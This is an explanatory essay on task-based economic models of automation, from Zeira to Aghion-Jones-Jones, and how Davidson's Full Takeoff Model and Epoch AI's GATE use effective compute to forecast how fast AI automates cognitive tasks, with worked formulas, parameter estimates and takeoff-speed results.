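# Task automation in compute-based models of AI takeoff: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE

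## The task continuum, from Zeira's growth model to AI forecasting

Task-based models of automation treat an economy's work as a large collection of tasks that people or machines can do, and describe technical progress as machines taking over more of them. Economists developed these models to study industrialisation and growth. Two forecasting models from the 2020s apply them to artificial intelligence, and in both, computing power determines how many tasks AI can do.

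Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM) is a simulation for estimating "takeoff speed". Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures this as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations could use it profitably for that task after at most a year of adjustment, and if enough copies could run to replace everyone who does the task now. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), is broader. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built it to simulate how investment, automation and economic growth change together as AI improves.

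Both forecasts depend on what happens in the years when AI can do some of the work and people still do the rest. AI that can do a fifth of the economy's tasks raises output, some of the extra output is invested in chips and research, and that investment produces AI that can do more. In the FTM, AI also takes over part of the research. A modeller therefore needs to calculate how much output rises when AI does a fifth of the tasks, or half, which is impossible in a model with only a "before AI" and an "after AI" state. The FTM and GATE both use a task continuum for this, which represents the economy's work as a range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1, with the tasks that are easiest to automate at the low end.

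### Zeira's machines

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, put this kind of production into a model of a growing economy, but the idea was older. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit Champernowne with the first task-based model, from 1961.

In Zeira's set-up a single final good, which people either consume or invest, comes out of many intermediate goods, which later writers call tasks. Workers can do every task by hand. For some tasks there is also a machine, which needs less labour and more capital. Whoever produces the task compares the two costs. In the notation of Nakamura and Zeira, the machine for task j takes k(j) units of capital, a unit of capital costs R per period in interest and depreciation, and the wage is w. The producer uses the machine only if

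R · k(j) ≤ w

Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs $20,000 a year in interest and wear. A firm that pays $40,000 for the work buys the machine. A firm in a country where the same work earns $5,000 keeps hiring people, even though it could buy the same machine. If we order tasks by machine cost, cheapest first, the automated ones run from 0 up to a border. A rise in wages relative to the cost of capital moves that border to the right.

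Wages in turn depend on the machines. In Zeira's (2005) *Machines as Engines of Growth*, machines increase the output of the tasks they do, which makes workers on the remaining tasks more productive because they have more of everything else to work with. Those workers' wages rise, and the next, costlier machine becomes worth buying. In this later version of the model, an economy's overall productivity determines how far this process goes. If productivity is high enough, growth never stops. At lower levels industrialisation stalls partway, and at very low levels wages never get high enough to make the first machine worth buying.

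The 1998 article's two main results concern differences between countries. Labour-saving technologies of this sort spread only to countries with high productivity, because only there are wages high enough to make them worthwhile. Adoption then widens the productivity gap between those countries and the rest. *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1995), an earlier version of the article, had already traced large and lasting gaps in output to small differences in underlying parameters.

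### Complementary tasks and the bottleneck effect

Some twenty years later, Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduced Zeira's model to its simplest form and found that it clashed with the historical record. In that form, output is a product of task quantities, each raised to a fixed power, with the powers adding up to one (a Cobb-Douglas function). If capital K does the automated tasks and labour L does the others, the whole thing collapses, up to a constant, to

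Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where A is the general level of technology and α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. Long-run growth in output per worker is then g/(1−α), with g the growth rate of A. If g is 1% a year, automation that lifts α from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%, and lifts capital's share of income from a third to a half as well. But machines spread through the American economy for most of the twentieth century while growth and the capital share both stayed roughly stable. Nakamura and Zeira concede a related fault: in the 1998 model labour's share of income eventually goes to zero.

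Aghion and colleagues changed the way tasks combine. They used a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = A · ( ∫₀¹ Xᵢ^ρ di )^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, and ρ is the substitution parameter, which determines how well more of one task makes up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 0 it equals one, which is Zeira's Cobb-Douglas case. When ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, and the scarce ones limit total output. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function, in which the weak links are the tasks that people still do themselves.

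The result is the bottleneck effect, also called the Baumol effect after the economist William Baumol, who pointed out in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. As machines make the automated tasks abundant, the price of those tasks falls, demand does not rise enough to compensate, and spending shifts towards the tasks that still need people. For example, if machines do half the tasks, and do 100 times as much of each as people do of each remaining task, then with ρ at −0.5 the automated half attracts only about 9% of total spending. This makes it harder to infer progress along the task continuum from AI companies' revenue, because once AI labour is plentiful, its share of GDP understates the share of tasks it does.

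The capital share now rises as more tasks are automated and falls as capital accumulates. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth is steady, and the capital share climbs from zero and levels off at about a third, even as the share of tasks done by people falls towards zero. Near-complete automation therefore need not make growth explode, but the economy in this example never reaches full automation. Both AI models instead assume that AI can do the last task with a finite amount of computing power, and that assumption has a lot to do with why their forecasts differ from this example.

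To fix Zeira's original model, Nakamura and Zeira instead let new labour tasks appear continually, which keeps labour's share above zero. For producers to take up every new task, however, their model needs an elasticity of substitution above one, whereas Aghion and colleagues assume it is below one. Like Aghion and colleagues, GATE and the FTM treat tasks as complements and keep the list of tasks fixed.

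### How much output partial automation adds

The CES function gives a formula for the gain from automating any share of tasks. Leave capital aside, set A to 1, and spread L workers evenly over the continuum, so that output equals L. Now let AI take over a share x of the tasks, and let the workers who did them move to the rest. Each remaining task gets L/(1−x) workers. If AI does k times as much of each automated task as people do of each remaining one, output becomes

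Y = L/(1−x) · [ x·k^ρ + (1−x) ]^(1/ρ)

When k is 1, the bracket equals 1 and output has risen by a factor of 1/(1−x). This is the minimum, because Davidson counts a task as automated only if AI at least matches human output on it. Aghion and colleagues equivalently require each automated task to get more capital than each remaining task gets labour.

For the maximum, let k grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, k^ρ shrinks to zero, the automated tasks drop out of the bracket, and only 1−x remains. The gain is then

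(1−x)^(1/ρ) / (1−x) = 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. AI that does half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8. Output doubles because people concentrate on the other half of the work, and it can then grow by up to another factor of four as AI labour on the automated half becomes abundant. For 20% of tasks the range is 1.25 to 1.95, and for 75% it is 4 to 64 (Davidson rounds these to 1.2–2 and 4–60). The table adds an intermediate case, and the same case under Zeira's unit elasticity.

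| Share of tasks AI does | AI matches human output per task | AI does 100 times as much per task | Unlimited AI labour | Unit elasticity, AI does 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.6 | 8 | 20 |
| 75% | 4 | 38 | 64 | 126 |

When AI can do 20% of tasks, running more of it adds almost nothing to output once it does 100 times as much per task as people do. Automating more kinds of task adds far more. Moving from 50% to 75% of tasks, for example, multiplies the ceiling on output by eight.

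In Zeira's case, where ρ = 0, the gain has no ceiling. As ρ rises towards zero, the exponent 1−1/ρ grows without bound, and at ρ = 0 the gain is k^x/(1−x), which keeps rising with k. With half the tasks automated, output is 20 times higher when k is 100 and 200 times higher when k is 10,000. Under unit elasticity, a 1% increase in any task adds the same percentage to output however plentiful that task already is, so the tasks left to humans never cap output. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the exponent drops to 1 and the ceiling falls to the level of the floor. Automating half the tasks then doubles output, and no amount of AI labour adds anything more. The gain from automation therefore depends heavily on ρ, and Davidson describes the evidence for its value as only "weakly-relevant".

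The formula also assumes that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If nobody moves, the ceiling for 50% automation falls from 8 to 4, and the floor falls to 1, meaning no gain. GATE lets users choose between free movement (the default) and no movement. The FTM assumes that workers move immediately.

As x approaches 1, the ceiling rises to infinity, which is implausible. The FTM avoids this by reserving a fixed fraction of tasks for physical capital, such as machines and equipment, which people and AI cannot replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise GDP about sixfold if the capital stock stayed the same.

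### From prices to training compute

Both AI models are linked to Zeira indirectly, through Aghion, Jones and Jones, who name his 1998 article as one of two papers they build on. The FTM's documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, names two sources: Aghion and colleagues' automation model and Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, a framework for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. It does not mention Zeira. GATE's bibliography includes Aghion and colleagues, Cotra and Davidson, but not Zeira.

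Davidson calls the FTM's treatment of automation "perhaps most similar" to a model in the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which does not cite Zeira either. Hanson first modeled computers as staying in a small sector until they could suddenly do any human job. He thought this too abrupt and replaced it with a continuum of job types from 0 to 1. People's productivity advantage over computers grows along this range, so computers do every job below a border and people do every job above it. The border moves up as computers get cheaper.

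Hanson drew a takeoff estimate from it. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large at the 75th percentile job as at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22% a year, then computers go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. The FTM also models computers replacing people along a range of jobs, but Hanson combined the jobs with unit elasticity, as in Zeira's model. In the FTM, tasks are complements, which puts a ceiling on output, as in the version by Aghion and colleagues.

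In the FTM and GATE, the range of tasks that AI can do depends mainly on the effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) used to train the largest AI system. For a task far enough beyond that range, a higher wage makes no difference until someone trains a bigger system. Zeira and Hanson did not link the range of tasks that machines can do to the computing power used to build them. In Zeira's model, machines exist for only some tasks, and relative prices determine which machines producers adopt. Nakamura and Zeira give the invented machines a "technology frontier" that moves outward over time, but they assume that movement rather than derive it from any input. Hanson's computers could do any job from the start, at a cost, so prices alone determine which jobs they do.

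Prices still affect automation indirectly in both AI models. Under Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" perform a task only if automating it would be profitable. In GATE, a hypothetical planner weighs spending on training against all other spending, so incentives affect when AI can perform a task but, as Epoch AI notes, not the order in which it becomes able to perform tasks. Neither model includes the international side of Zeira's theory. Both treat the world as one economy, so they cannot represent the 1998 article's central case, in which a low-wage country leaves capable machines unused.

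## How effective compute sets the share of tasks AI can do

Training an AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can get more out of a training run by spending more money, by buying chips that do more operations per dollar, or by using algorithms that learn more from each operation. Davidson multiplies the three together:

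effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software efficiency measures how efficient algorithms are relative to those of a base year, which is 2020 in the FTM. If later algorithms reach the same result with a tenth of the operations, each FLOP counts as ten. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when GATE came out, performs about 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar of its price. If a developer ran $100 million worth of H100s for a year, using algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, it would put 10^27 effective FLOP into training, leaving aside buildings, electricity and idle time.

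Davidson's best guess for T, the full-automation requirement, is 10^36 effective FLOP. He means that experts in 2020 could have trained AI that does every cognitive task if they had received that much computing power and two to five years to experiment with it. His estimate for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks is 10^32 effective FLOP. The effective FLOP gap is the distance between these thresholds, which is four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). He interpolates for shares between 20% and 100%, as he explains in a forum post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. The $100 million run in the example falls five OOMs short of the lower threshold.

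A figure such as 20% of tasks depends on how much each task counts. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the share of all pay in 2020 that people earned doing it. The tasks are the smallest steps of a job, and "cognitive" covers any step that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. Part of a plumber's work therefore counts, such as diagnosing a leak, but turning a wrench does not. With these weights, 20% of tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year, because world GDP was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labour. Davidson thought 5% was too low a starting point, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles could account for it, and 50% was too high, because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

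Weighting tasks by their pay in a fixed year stops a task from losing importance when AI makes it cheaper, but the choice of year still matters. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work suggested repeating the analysis with pay from 2000 or 2010, because automation may already have made work such as translation look unimportant.

### Davidson's evidence for the gap

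The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured AI progress as water rising over a landscape in which height represents how hard a task is for machines. If the area of land is proportional to 2020 pay, the effective FLOP gap is how far the water must rise from covering a fifth of the land to covering the highest peak. Nobody has measured these heights, so Davidson relies on indirect evidence from machine learning and biology, which he thinks can only "weakly inform" the size of the gap.

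Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's language models. Davidson estimates that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs. Having used both, he guesses that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or about five OOMs, before it could do all of them. This estimate depends on his own sense of how much better GPT-3 was. Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of GPT benchmark performance involve less guesswork and suggest a similar gap, with the easiest benchmark passing 90% four or five OOMs before the hardest.

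Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a 10% larger human brain may add about 4.5 IQ points. If AI models scale the same way, a model ten times larger gains about 110 points, because a tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%. Davidson thinks a rise in IQ from 45 to 155 would be enough to cross the gap. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the larger model needs about 100 times as much, a gap of two OOMs. The gap would be one OOM if compute grew only in proportion to size, as it does in people, since those with larger brains do not get extra years of experience. But AI has a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. Davidson therefore raises this estimate to two or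 three OOMs.

The training horizon, a concept from Cotra's biological anchors, is roughly how long a model must work before its developers can tell whether a change to it helped. Each such test takes about 10^5 times as much compute if it requires a month of work rather than ten seconds. If short horizons are enough for a fifth of tasks and the rest need long ones, the gap between the compute needed for that fifth and for all tasks exceeds five orders of magnitude. Davidson puts little weight on this argument because he considers the concept's usefulness debatable.

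Finally, it may be hard to automate only part of a job. AI that writes a presentation from a formatted plan saves little time if someone must first produce a plan in that format. Davidson gives an example with 100 basic tasks and larger assignments that each require 90 of them. Suppose AI becomes useful in an assignment only once it can do 80 of its 90 tasks. Because the assignments overlap so much, AI is useful in almost none of them until it can do nearly 90 of the basic tasks, and soon afterwards it is useful in almost all. In that case, by the time AI can readily do 20% of the economy's work, it would be close to doing all of it.

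| Consideration | Gap it suggests to Davidson | Weight he gives it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of T | A low T caps the gap | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Lower threshold is above 10^27 | 3 |
| Differences between domains | About 5 OOMs, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Improvement within a domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Training horizon | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size among people | 2–3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
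| Brain size among animals | About 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller, no figure | 4 |

Davidson's overall figure of four OOMs draws on a weighted average of these readings, though he would not be surprised if the answer were one or eight. His estimate also depends on T. He would guess two or three OOMs if T were 10^30, and five or six if it were 10^38 or more. He calls the readings "very tentative" and thinks T is the only input that is both more important than this one and as uncertain.

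The reviewer objected that much of this evidence measures something else. The compute needed to go from a weak to a strong Go player, for example, is weak evidence of how much separates the easiest paid task from the hardest. The reviewer also noted that several of the figures are lower bounds, so the estimate should use the largest of them, not their average. These are good objections, and they raise the estimate above four OOMs. It is unclear how far above, because the difficulty of partial automation lowers the estimate by an amount Davidson doesn't quantify.

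### GATE's automation function

GATE takes the idea of a gap from Davidson and turns it into an explicit function. With C for effective compute, f₀ for the share of tasks already automated at the start, Δ for the gap in OOMs, and logarithms to base 10, the share of tasks AI can do is

f(C) = f₀, if C ≤ T/10^Δ

f(C) = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · [log C − log(T/10^Δ)] / Δ, if C lies between T/10^Δ and T

f(C) = 1, if C > T

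The share stays flat up to a threshold, then rises by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. For example, suppose T is 10^36, the gap is four OOMs and the starting share is 10%. AI can then do 10% of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP, 32.5% at 10^33, 55% at 10^34 and 100% at 10^36. If the gap were two OOMs, the share would stay at 10% until 10^34 and then rise twice as fast.

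Epoch AI's defaults are a T of 10^36.5 and a starting share of 10%. It sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which it estimates at 5 × 10^25 effective FLOP. That distance is 10.8 OOMs and the default fraction is 0.55 (a heading in the paper gives 0.52), so the gap is about 5.9 OOMs. The share starts to rise near 10^30.6 effective FLOP, and each OOM after that adds about 15 percentage points. Epoch AI chose the fraction by assuming that AI would begin to automate more of the economy after training compute had grown at its then-current rate for about another decade. It describes the evidence as weak and lets users choose any fraction from 0.4 to 0.8.

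T is not quite comparable between the two models. GATE's figure comes from Cotra, whose estimates assume 2020 algorithms, but GATE sets software efficiency to 1 in 2025. Epoch AI cites algorithmic progress of about 0.4 OOMs a year, which would amount to two OOMs over those five years. In the FTM's units, GATE's T would therefore be closer to 10^38.5 than 10^36.5. The paper mentions no adjustment for this.

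### Running time as a substitute for training

A developer trains a model once and can then copy it freely, but every use of the model takes more computation. Computation for training and computation for running the model can partly substitute for each other. For example, a model can match one with more training by reasoning for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks longer running time could lower the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. He calculates that by the time anyone trains AI with 10^36 effective FLOP, the world's chips could run about ten trillion copies of it, which leaves a lot of computing power for longer reasoning.

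The reviewer found this trade-off switched off in the FTM and argued for turning it on, with a limit of about three OOMs. In GATE it is part of the main equations:

C_total = C_train × ι^(1/m)

Here ι (iota) is how many times more running compute a task may use than the minimum, and m is the number of OOMs of running compute that replace one OOM of training. Epoch AI sets m to 2 and caps ι at 10^5, so extra running compute can replace at most 2.5 OOMs of training. The automation function takes C_total as its input. With the default T of 10^36.5, AI can therefore do every task once the largest training run reaches 10^34.

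Doing every task at that point would be very expensive. GATE calculates how much computation a "digital worker", the AI equivalent of one person, needs each year for task i:

R(i) = max(1, C(i)/C_train)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

C(i) is the training compute at which AI can do task i without extra running time. The second factor is the minimum compute needed to run AI on the task, which rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI bases the lower figure on reading printed characters and the upper one on estimates for the human brain. One H100 can perform 10^15 FLOP in about a second, while 10^24 FLOP a year would take 33 H100s running continuously.

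The first factor is a penalty for too little training. A task that needs ten times more training than the model has had takes 100 times as much compute to run. For the hardest task and a training run of 10^34, the penalty is 10^5, and one digital worker would need the equivalent of 3.3 million H100s at 2025 software efficiency. If a task needs over 2.5 orders of magnitude more training than the model has had, the model can't do it, however long it runs.

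Therefore, f(C) is the share of tasks that AI can technically do. How much AI labour the economy uses on each of these tasks, which economists call the intensive margin, depends on running costs, so a comparison of machine costs with wages, like Zeira's, becomes relevant again here. Davidson's "readily automate" test already takes these costs into account, but he expects them to matter little because renting enough chips to match one brain cost about $10 an hour when he wrote the *Takeoff speeds report*, and prices were falling.

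### A single, fixed order of tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) also orders tasks by complexity and lets technical progress automate increasingly complex ones. Epoch AI describes GATE's approach as similar, but Korinek and Suh leave open how tasks are distributed by complexity. If there is a most complex task, automation can reach it, and wages then collapse. If complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. GATE's function has a finite T, so it covers only the case with a most complex task. Its straight line spreads the remaining tasks evenly over the last six OOMs.

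One can always rank tasks by the compute at which AI first manages them, but it is questionable to assume that the ranking never changes. Davidson lists many reasons why a task might suit AI, including plentiful data and answers that are easy to check, and developers can change some of these by collecting data or building specialised systems. Epoch AI concedes that tasks in GATE differ only in complexity, and that it left out distinctions such as the one between routine and non-routine work to keep the model simple.

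"GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation" considers the model's failure to distinguish physical from cognitive work especially consequential, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. It defends the omission on the grounds that nobody has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or what robots would need to do them. The omission makes GATE's T hard to interpret. T applies to essentially all work, including plumbing and construction, but its estimate is based largely on the computing power of brains, and digital workers in GATE need chips but no bodies. Davidson's model avoids part of this problem by counting only cognitive tasks and reserving others for physical capital.

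Neither model lets new tasks appear. In the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's work on automation, new tasks in which people have an advantage keep arising and offset the loss of old ones, much as in Nakamura and Zeira's repair of the 1998 model. Davidson acknowledges that the real list of tasks changes. Epoch AI notes that some commentators expect new tasks to rule out full automation, and says it left new tasks out because they would complicate the computation and because labour markets are not the model's main focus. The objection is strongest for the years of partial automation, when new work for people would hold the automated share below GATE's line. It is weaker near T, because AI that can do everything people can do would presumably handle the new tasks too. The reviewer raised the opposite possibility, that AI will do valuable kinds of thinking that people never could,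 which would raise output before full automation. The FTM ignores this possibility too.

Both models also leave out data as a factor in AI progress. Epoch AI says in its documentation for GATE's online playground that AI in the model improves only through more computation and better algorithms, and that the model's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones. The GATE paper adds that a shortage of data could make the model's automation dates too early, especially for tasks that involve physical experiments. Davidson thinks the omission could cause errors in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can produce the data they need.

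Treating all algorithmic progress as one multiplier causes errors in both directions. Epoch AI points out that some advances reduce the compute needed for existing abilities while others create new ones, and that an advance may help large models more than small ones. The reviewer quantified this last point by comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a multiplier that is right at 10^24 FLOP would be about 150 times too small at 10^36. Three such advances would make it too small by a factor of several million, and T would be much closer than it appears. In the other direction, Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 physical FLOP. Even at GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency,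 10^5, a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP takes 10^29 physical FLOP, which is within that range.

### Measuring today's share

It is uncertain where on the line AI stands now, and the two models start at very different points. Davidson inferred in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year and automating 1% would add about $500 billion to GDP. GATE starts at 10%, which includes tasks that computers took over long ago. Epoch AI based this figure on the share of world output spent on computing, which had reached 0.1% by the 2000s and implies 10% under GATE's production function. It also used Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Both starting shares are inferred from spending or wages using an economic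 model.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

The share of the economy's tasks that AI could do may be higher than 2.5%, because a project combines many tasks and one bad step can spoil the result. For example, if every project had ten steps that all had to succeed, each independently and with the same probability, a 2.5% success rate on projects would correspond to 69% on each step, and a 40% rate would correspond to 91%. In that case, AI could already do most of the steps in 2025, and the index could rise steeply just because the remaining failures became rarer.

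Freelance projects are also a poor sample of the economy. They leave out most of what managers, nurses and teachers do, including cognitive tasks that Davidson's model would weight by pay. An agent that succeeded on 40% of projects would not have "readily automated" 40% of them, because the client would still have to check which results were good and pay someone to redo the rest. A figure comparable with f(C) would require success rates on tasks sampled in proportion to pay, and the cost of running the agents and correcting their mistakes.

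## Davidson's forecast of takeoff speed

The FTM simulates the world economy in short time steps. In each step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines the share of tasks AI can do. The simulation then calculates how much the economy produces and how much research gets done with AI doing that share. More output and better technology allow a larger training run in the next step, which in turn raises the share of tasks AI can do.

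### One time step

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* places three CES production functions at the core of the model: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. Labour and general productivity grow at rates set in advance, while capital, compute and automation depend on what the previous time step produced.

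Suppose the largest training run reaches 10^32 effective FLOP, so that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. GDP rises, so the same share of GDP buys more chips. Research also speeds up, because AI takes over some of the researchers' tasks and they concentrate on the rest. Davidson assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than the average task, so AI at this level might already do 40% of them. The effects of automation and extra funding multiply, so if funding doubles the inputs to hardware research and AI doubles them again, the inputs quadruple.

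Davidson uses a semi-endogenous growth model to represent how research improves technology. In this model, each improvement takes more research than the one before. In the historical data he fits it to, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has doubled FLOP per dollar about five times, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has doubled software efficiency only about 1.25 times.

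Physical limits slow both hardware and software research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI, without extra laboratories or machines, would speed up hardware research at most about a hundredfold. Software research requires few machines other than computers, so its limit is the computing power available for experiments.

Davidson expects companies and governments to "wake up" to AI's economic potential, and he places this at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. After wake-up in the simulation, annual growth in the people and equipment used for hardware research rises from about 4% to 17%, and annual growth in the software research workforce rises from about 20% to 25%. World spending on AI computing power starts to double about every three years, and the share of it that goes to the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

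### From eight years to three

Davidson first estimates how fast takeoff would be if developers used their AI systems only for demonstrations and got no help from them. The effective FLOP gap is four OOMs. Developers cross about one of these quickly by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's AI chips. The other three depend on more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which together add about 0.4 OOMs a year. Crossing the whole gap takes about eight years, an average of 0.5 OOMs a year.

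The full simulation, still without AI automation, takes about 12 years. It includes complications that the simple calculation omits, such as the delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it, and researchers duplicating each other's work. Adding automation shortens the takeoff to about five years. Most of the acceleration in Davidson's forecast therefore comes from AI doing research and raising output. A reader who doubts that AI will speed up research much has reason to expect a takeoff closer to a decade.

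These figures use a single best guess for every parameter. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeated the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. In each run, a parameter had an even chance of falling between its conservative value and the best guess or between the best guess and its aggressive value. Some parameters were correlated, so a run with fast growth in software spending, for example, tended to have fast growth in hardware spending too. Epoch AI had coded the model, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can run it with other values.

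The analysis also excluded draws that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Many of these combined a low T with a wide gap, which would put the 20% threshold close to or below the level of models developers had already trained. Removing them lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the chance that research is much easier to automate than other work lowered the median takeoff further, to about three years.

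| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median date of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2043 |
| Main analysis, counting only AI research tasks | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 | – |
| Lower T (median 10^31) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 2033 |
| Davidson's own beliefs | 0.3 | 3 | 20 | – |

The takeoff figures from the simulations leave out runs in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100, which were more than a tenth of the runs in the main analysis. The model's website gives slightly different medians of 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for full automation.

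Davidson's own forecast is wider than the simulated range at both ends. He adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI progress might jump. He also lengthens takeoff by about 30% in general, because the simulation ignores many of the ordinary frictions of developing and deploying AI. In his forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he puts the probability of a takeoff of under three years at about 30% for AI research tasks alone, compared with about 50% for the economy as a whole. Takeoff in AI research takes longer by this measure because it starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it can already do more than a fifth of the tasks in AI research.

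T has the most influence on takeoff speed, followed by the gap. A lower T limits how wide the gap can be. It also lets developers reach the gap while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can cross much of the gap just by raising that share.

The penalty for running research in parallel is third in Davidson's ranking. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up work by a factor of 1.6 if the exponent is 0.7, but by only 7% if it is 0.1, and the lower exponent delays full automation by about five years in the best-guess run. The returns to software research rank fourth. Davidson's ranking was made by changing one parameter at a time while keeping the others at their best guesses. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* notes that the order could change if the other parameters took different values, and asks for an average over all of them.

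### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

In the FTM, a slower takeoff means that full automation arrives earlier, if T stays the same. Suppose T is 10^36 effective FLOP. With a gap of four OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32. With a gap of six, it can do so at 10^30, which developers reach years earlier. Going from 20% to full automation then takes longer, but developers have AI's help, and the money it brings in, for more of the way to 10^36.

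This also makes the date of full automation less sensitive to T than one might expect. With a T of 10^33 and a gap of three OOMs, Davidson's model gives 2038. Making T a million times higher and widening the gap to six OOMs delays the date by only 12 years, to 2050. In Cotra's biological anchors framework, which has no acceleration from AI, the same two cases are 19 years apart. Davidson concludes that full automation will probably come by 2060 unless T is very high and the gap is narrow.

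However, part of this effect comes from a shortcut in the FTM's code, which also uses the gap to set the thresholds below 20%. Automation therefore begins one and a half gaps below T, which is 10^30 with Davidson's best guesses. Suppose we learn that the hardest tasks need 10^39 rather than 10^36, and the 20% threshold stays the same. The gap grows to seven OOMs, automation begins at 10^28.5, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. But learning that the hardest tasks need more compute shouldn't lower our estimate for the easiest ones. One could defend the link by arguing that tasks which are spread out above 20% are probably spread out below it too, but that's an empirical guess, and it affects when the investment boom begins.

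Moving one slider changes a single parameter, but learning something about the world can change several at once. If AI turns out to be hard to fit into existing workplaces, the gap may be wider, but the bottlenecks in research may also be worse. Takeoff would then be slower, and full automation could still come later.

### What the simulation leaves out

The FTM has no delay between developing an AI system and using it. Davidson agrees that this makes the forecast too fast in general, but he expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no customers to win over. His definition of "readily automate" also allows for up to a year of adjustment, and he partly accounts for the difficulty of adjusting by choosing a narrower gap.

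The reviewer didn't think a narrower gap was an adequate substitute for a delay that shrinks as AI improves. Both shorten takeoff, but the path can look completely different. Near full automation, software progress in the simulation can accelerate without limit, which requires the delay between an advance and its use to fall towards zero. If training and deploying a new system always takes at least three months, for example, improvements can't arrive every week. This objection seems right for the final year or two of the simulation but matters less for earlier years.

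Progress could also come in jumps. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if a new trick similar to chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, rapidly took AI the rest of the way. A multiplier on compute can't represent such an advance. Davidson finds the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing and gives a probability of about 6% to a large one near the human range, meaning more than ten years of earlier progress at once. The evidence so far favours Davidson. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds one relevant break in the trends, around 2024, when developers began to use much more computing power while models answer. This change sped up progress on long tasks but didn't overturn the compute-based approach.

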